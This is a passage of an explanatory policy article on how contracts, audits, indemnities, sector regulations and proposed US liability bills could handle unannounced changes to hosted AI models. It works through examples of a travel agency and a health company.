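Among the contracts that Facchini compared, Mistral's comes closest to the second promise. It offers reasonable notice before ending a service but doesn't specify how many days. Together AI's terms don't guarantee stability unless an order form does, so a large customer may be able to negotiate a guarantee. Anthropic could start by moving its 60-day notice period from its documentation into its contract.

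A provider may need to change a model without giving 60 days' notice, for example if attackers are using it to break into hospitals. A contract could let the provider act at once and tell deployers the same day. In the travel agency's case, same-day notice could have reduced the delay from ten days to one and the refund losses from $630,000 to about $63,000. Providers could abuse this exception by claiming urgency where there is none, and they don't always explain short notice. OpenAI gave no reason for halving its notice for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. A contract could require the provider to state its reason and to cover the deployer's losses if the reason turns out to be false.

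Providers also make many small changes. If they sent a notice about each one, most deployers would soon stop reading the notices, including the important ones, because testing would rarely be worth the money. In the example above, the $2,000 test removes six-sevenths of the expected loss, so it is worth running only for changes with an expected loss above about $2,300. If the provider sent 50 notices a year about changes with an expected loss of $100 each, testing after every notice would cost a deployer $100,000 and save it about $4,300.

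The provider could instead email deployers only when its own test results shift by more than an agreed amount, and list every other change in a public log. An engineer at the agency who saw errors rising could then look up what had changed that day. The provider's tests might not include refund questions, so the agency would still need its own tests.

Storing an old model version's weights is cheap, but keeping it running takes expensive chips that must be ready even when few requests arrive. Suppose the smallest workable setup costs $25 an hour, or $219,000 a year. Each deployer's share is $2,190 if 100 still use that version and $73,000 if only three do. A provider could therefore guarantee a version for a fixed period, then charge the remaining deployers what it costs to run.

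A contract also cannot guarantee that a version will always be available. Anthropic's Claude Fable line was unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026, according to Facchini, so any deployer that relied on it needed a second model.

### Version records and re-audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit. The result counts as evidence for up to a year, even if the provider replaces the model the day after the audit. Facchini proposes that providers announce such changes and that each announcement trigger a new audit, instead of a fixed date. Every response from a model would also include the model name the deployer requested, the model that produced the response and a fingerprint of the setup. Deployers would save their exact instructions and scoring rules so they could tell a change in the model from a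 change in the test.

No provider has to do this, and Facchini leaves open what a standard for the version record should contain. The contents matter because OpenAI's fingerprints vary so much that a duty to repeat the audit after each new fingerprint would never end. The provider would have to separate routine changes from those that could affect answers.

Repeating an automated test can be quick. Facchini's October run with Claude sent 5,400 requests in a little over an hour. Having an independent auditor review the results takes longer and costs more. A workable rule could require an automated test after each announced change, and a full audit only if the results changed by more than a set amount.

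Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a group, because the bias toward founders from elite universities persisted from one model to the next. Group audits would suit a tendency that most models share, but they would do little for the travel agency, whose assistant went wrong because one version misread refund rules more often than the previous one.

### Indemnities for unannounced changes

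A contract could require the provider to indemnify a deployer for losses from a change only if the provider failed to announce it. Providers' standard indemnities include no such term.

Providers might have a reason to offer an indemnity for unannounced changes. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI software could encourage people to use the software and commit Microsoft to preventing infringement. An indemnity for changes could reassure cautious buyers in the same way.

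A provider can avoid most of the risk of one update harming many deployers at once by sending notices, which cost about $50 per deployer in the example. This weakens the objection a provider would make, that it would have to raise its prices to cover that risk.

Accidental changes are harder to handle because a provider cannot announce a change it hasn't noticed, such as the bugs that affected Claude in 2025. The indemnity could cover these changes only up to a cap, or only from the day the provider learned of them.

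A provider could also sell the indemnity as an option, so that customers with little at stake don't have to pay for it. The deployers most likely to suffer losses would then be the most eager to buy it, which would push up the price. The provider could limit this by asking buyers to test regularly, as an insurer might.

### Clauses in public contracts

Governments buy enough software to insist on terms that a small company can't get. In April 2025 the White House budget office, in memorandum M-25-22, directed federal agencies toward contracts that require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features or components. A provider could argue that replacing a model with a newer one adds no feature, so an agency would do better to name model changes in the clause.

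Guidance like this doesn't change a supplier's contract by itself. OpenAI's government agreement, for example, does not require notice of updates in advance.

A provider might refuse to create a special process for one customer, or charge heavily for it. But once it has identified what changed and written a notice for a government agency, it can send the same notice to every other deployer at almost no extra cost. A clause in a few large public contracts could therefore help thousands of companies that never negotiated their own contracts.

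### Rules for medical devices and banks

Regulators of some industries already control changes to products and suppliers. In December 2022, Congress authorized the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may require one. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

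These plans address the problem of too many notices, because the manufacturer and the regulator sort changes in advance. They are hard to apply to hosted models. If the health company's dosing assistant counts as a medical device, the health company needs the plan, but it cannot describe changes that the model provider makes without telling it.

An FDA rule on suppliers comes closer to a change-notice duty. Since February 2026, the FDA has required device manufacturers to follow ISO 13485, an international quality standard. Where applicable, a manufacturer must get its supplier's written agreement to notify the manufacturer before making a change that affects whether the supplied product meets the manufacturer's requirements. The duty falls on the manufacturer, so a model provider can refuse to sign. The health company would then have to find another provider or run a model on its own hardware.

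The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, works in a similar way for banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must record, test and approve changes to their own systems. Their contracts with technology suppliers must cover service levels and termination rights. For critical or important functions, a contract must also include:

- precise performance targets;
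- notice periods, and a duty on the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels;
- rights to inspect and audit the supplier;
- a transition period if the arrangement ends.

A bank that uses a hosted model to assess loans could rely on these requirements when it negotiates, but the duty to report depends on the agreed service levels. If those cover only uptime, an update that makes the model's loan decisions worse may not trigger a report. The bank would have to agree on an accuracy target with its provider, and most providers avoid promising accuracy.

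Providers could object that rules for heart monitors and banks would burden companies that use AI for trivial tasks. Both sets of rules partly address this objection because they cover only certain industries, and DORA's strictest terms apply only to important functions. The travel agency has no comparable regulator, so it would need another source of bargaining power.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

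In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft law for US states to adopt. The act would treat a frontier model as a product even when a company supplies it as a service, and its developer as the manufacturer. The model's outputs would count as part of the product. A provider sued over a wrong dose could therefore no longer argue that the model's output, like the text of the mushroom book, is not a product.

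The bill covers general models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they operated without meaningful human control. A provider might dispute whether the model behind a refund assistant meets that test.

The developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning and written instructions would not count as substantial alterations, so the health company's setup of its dosing assistant probably wouldn't either. For other changes, a court would ask whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen them when it released the model or last updated it.

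Developers, resellers and deployers that helped cause the harm would share liability. Suppose again that a jury finds the provider 60% at fault for the patient's $1 million loss. The patient could probably collect the full amount from the health company, which could then claim $600,000 from the provider. The bill would void any clause that required the health company to indemnify the developer for this liability. It would also void some contractual limits on claims, though the wording is loose and a provider could argue that it covers only clauses that choose the court or governing law.

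The bill contains no duty to announce changes, but several provisions would encourage notice:

- Courts would consider whether the developer tested the model again after a material improvement or a change in how companies deploy it.
- A model could be defective if the developer knew of a risk and failed to warn deployers.
- When dividing the cost, courts would consider how much each company knew about the model's behavior. A provider that kept an update secret could expect a larger share.
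- Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If they failed to produce them, a court could draw conclusions against them.

The bill would do less for the travel agency. It relies on each state's existing product liability law to decide what counts as a defect and does not define harm, so the economic loss rule would probably still block a claim for lost money.

Voiding indemnities could also block deals that suit both sides. A large hospital group with its own testing staff might be the cheapest cost avoider and might gladly accept the risk for a lower price, but the bill would stop it from promising to cover the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute justifies the ban by arguing that developers routinely push liability onto companies with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. That describes the travel agency much better than the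 hospital group, so a narrower ban could cover only standard terms that the customer had no chance to negotiate.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on September 29, 2025. The bill would let people sue a developer for a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. It counts financial injury as harm, which would remove the main obstacle for a traveler who lost $300.

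The travel agency might gain nothing from the bill. The title of this part mentions harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. If the agency refused to honor the 2,100 wrong promises, the travelers could bring a class action against the provider for $630,000. If it honored them, the travelers would have no loss to claim for, and the agency would need to persuade a court that the bill let a company sue. The bill would therefore favor an agency that refused to pay its customers over one that paid them.

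The bill also doesn't clearly address updates. A claimant alleging a defect must generally show that it existed when the developer sold or distributed the product. For a missing warning, the claimant must show what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product "left the developer's control". Like the Restatement, the bill doesn't specify when the sale of a hosted model happens. Congress could fix this by stating that the provider distributes a hosted model again whenever it changes the model.

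A traveler would have an easier claim if the provider had stated that a pinned version would not change and then changed it. The traveler could argue that the broken promise caused the loss. The bill does not require the traveler to have a contract with the provider.

Contracts could not unreasonably limit a developer's liability under the bill, or take away a claimant's rights. Courts would have to decide whether a cap of twelve months' fees is unreasonable.

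A court would have to dismiss a deployer from a case if the developer was a party to it and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer couldn't pay or was beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable instead and could then seek to recover the money and its own legal fees from the developer.

By Shavell's argument, a health company that expects a court to dismiss it from the case has less reason to test its assistant after an update. The effect might be limited because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The patient could therefore probably still sue the health company for negligence in state court.

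| Point | Future of Life Institute's model bill | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Level of government | State | Federal |
| Purely financial loss | Depends on existing state law | Covered, but companies may be unable to sue |
| Deployer | Shares liability if it helped cause the harm | Usually dismissed if the developer can pay |
| Contract terms | Voids indemnities that protect the developer | Voids unreasonable limits on liability |
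| Effect of an update | Courts consider whether the developer tested again after some changes | Unclear |
| Duty to announce changes | None | None |

### Prospects in Congress

The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee, and the bill was still there in the record on PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. According to PolicyRisk, Senator Peter Welch joined as a sponsor in March 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin is leaving the Senate then, so other supporters would have to reintroduce it.

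In October 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable when those agents break into computer systems, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to hold AI companies responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. This division fits the idea that each side should answer for what it controls, but the bill would not cover a refund assistant that gives wrong answers.

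At a Senate hearing on the subject, the law professor Paul Ohm said that existing state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most Republicans on the panel put more weight on competing with China. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called them "morally binding", but a deployer cannot sue over a moral commitment.

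Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Trump has urged Congress to hold back on AI regulation and could veto any bill that passes, though a two-thirds vote in each chamber would override him.
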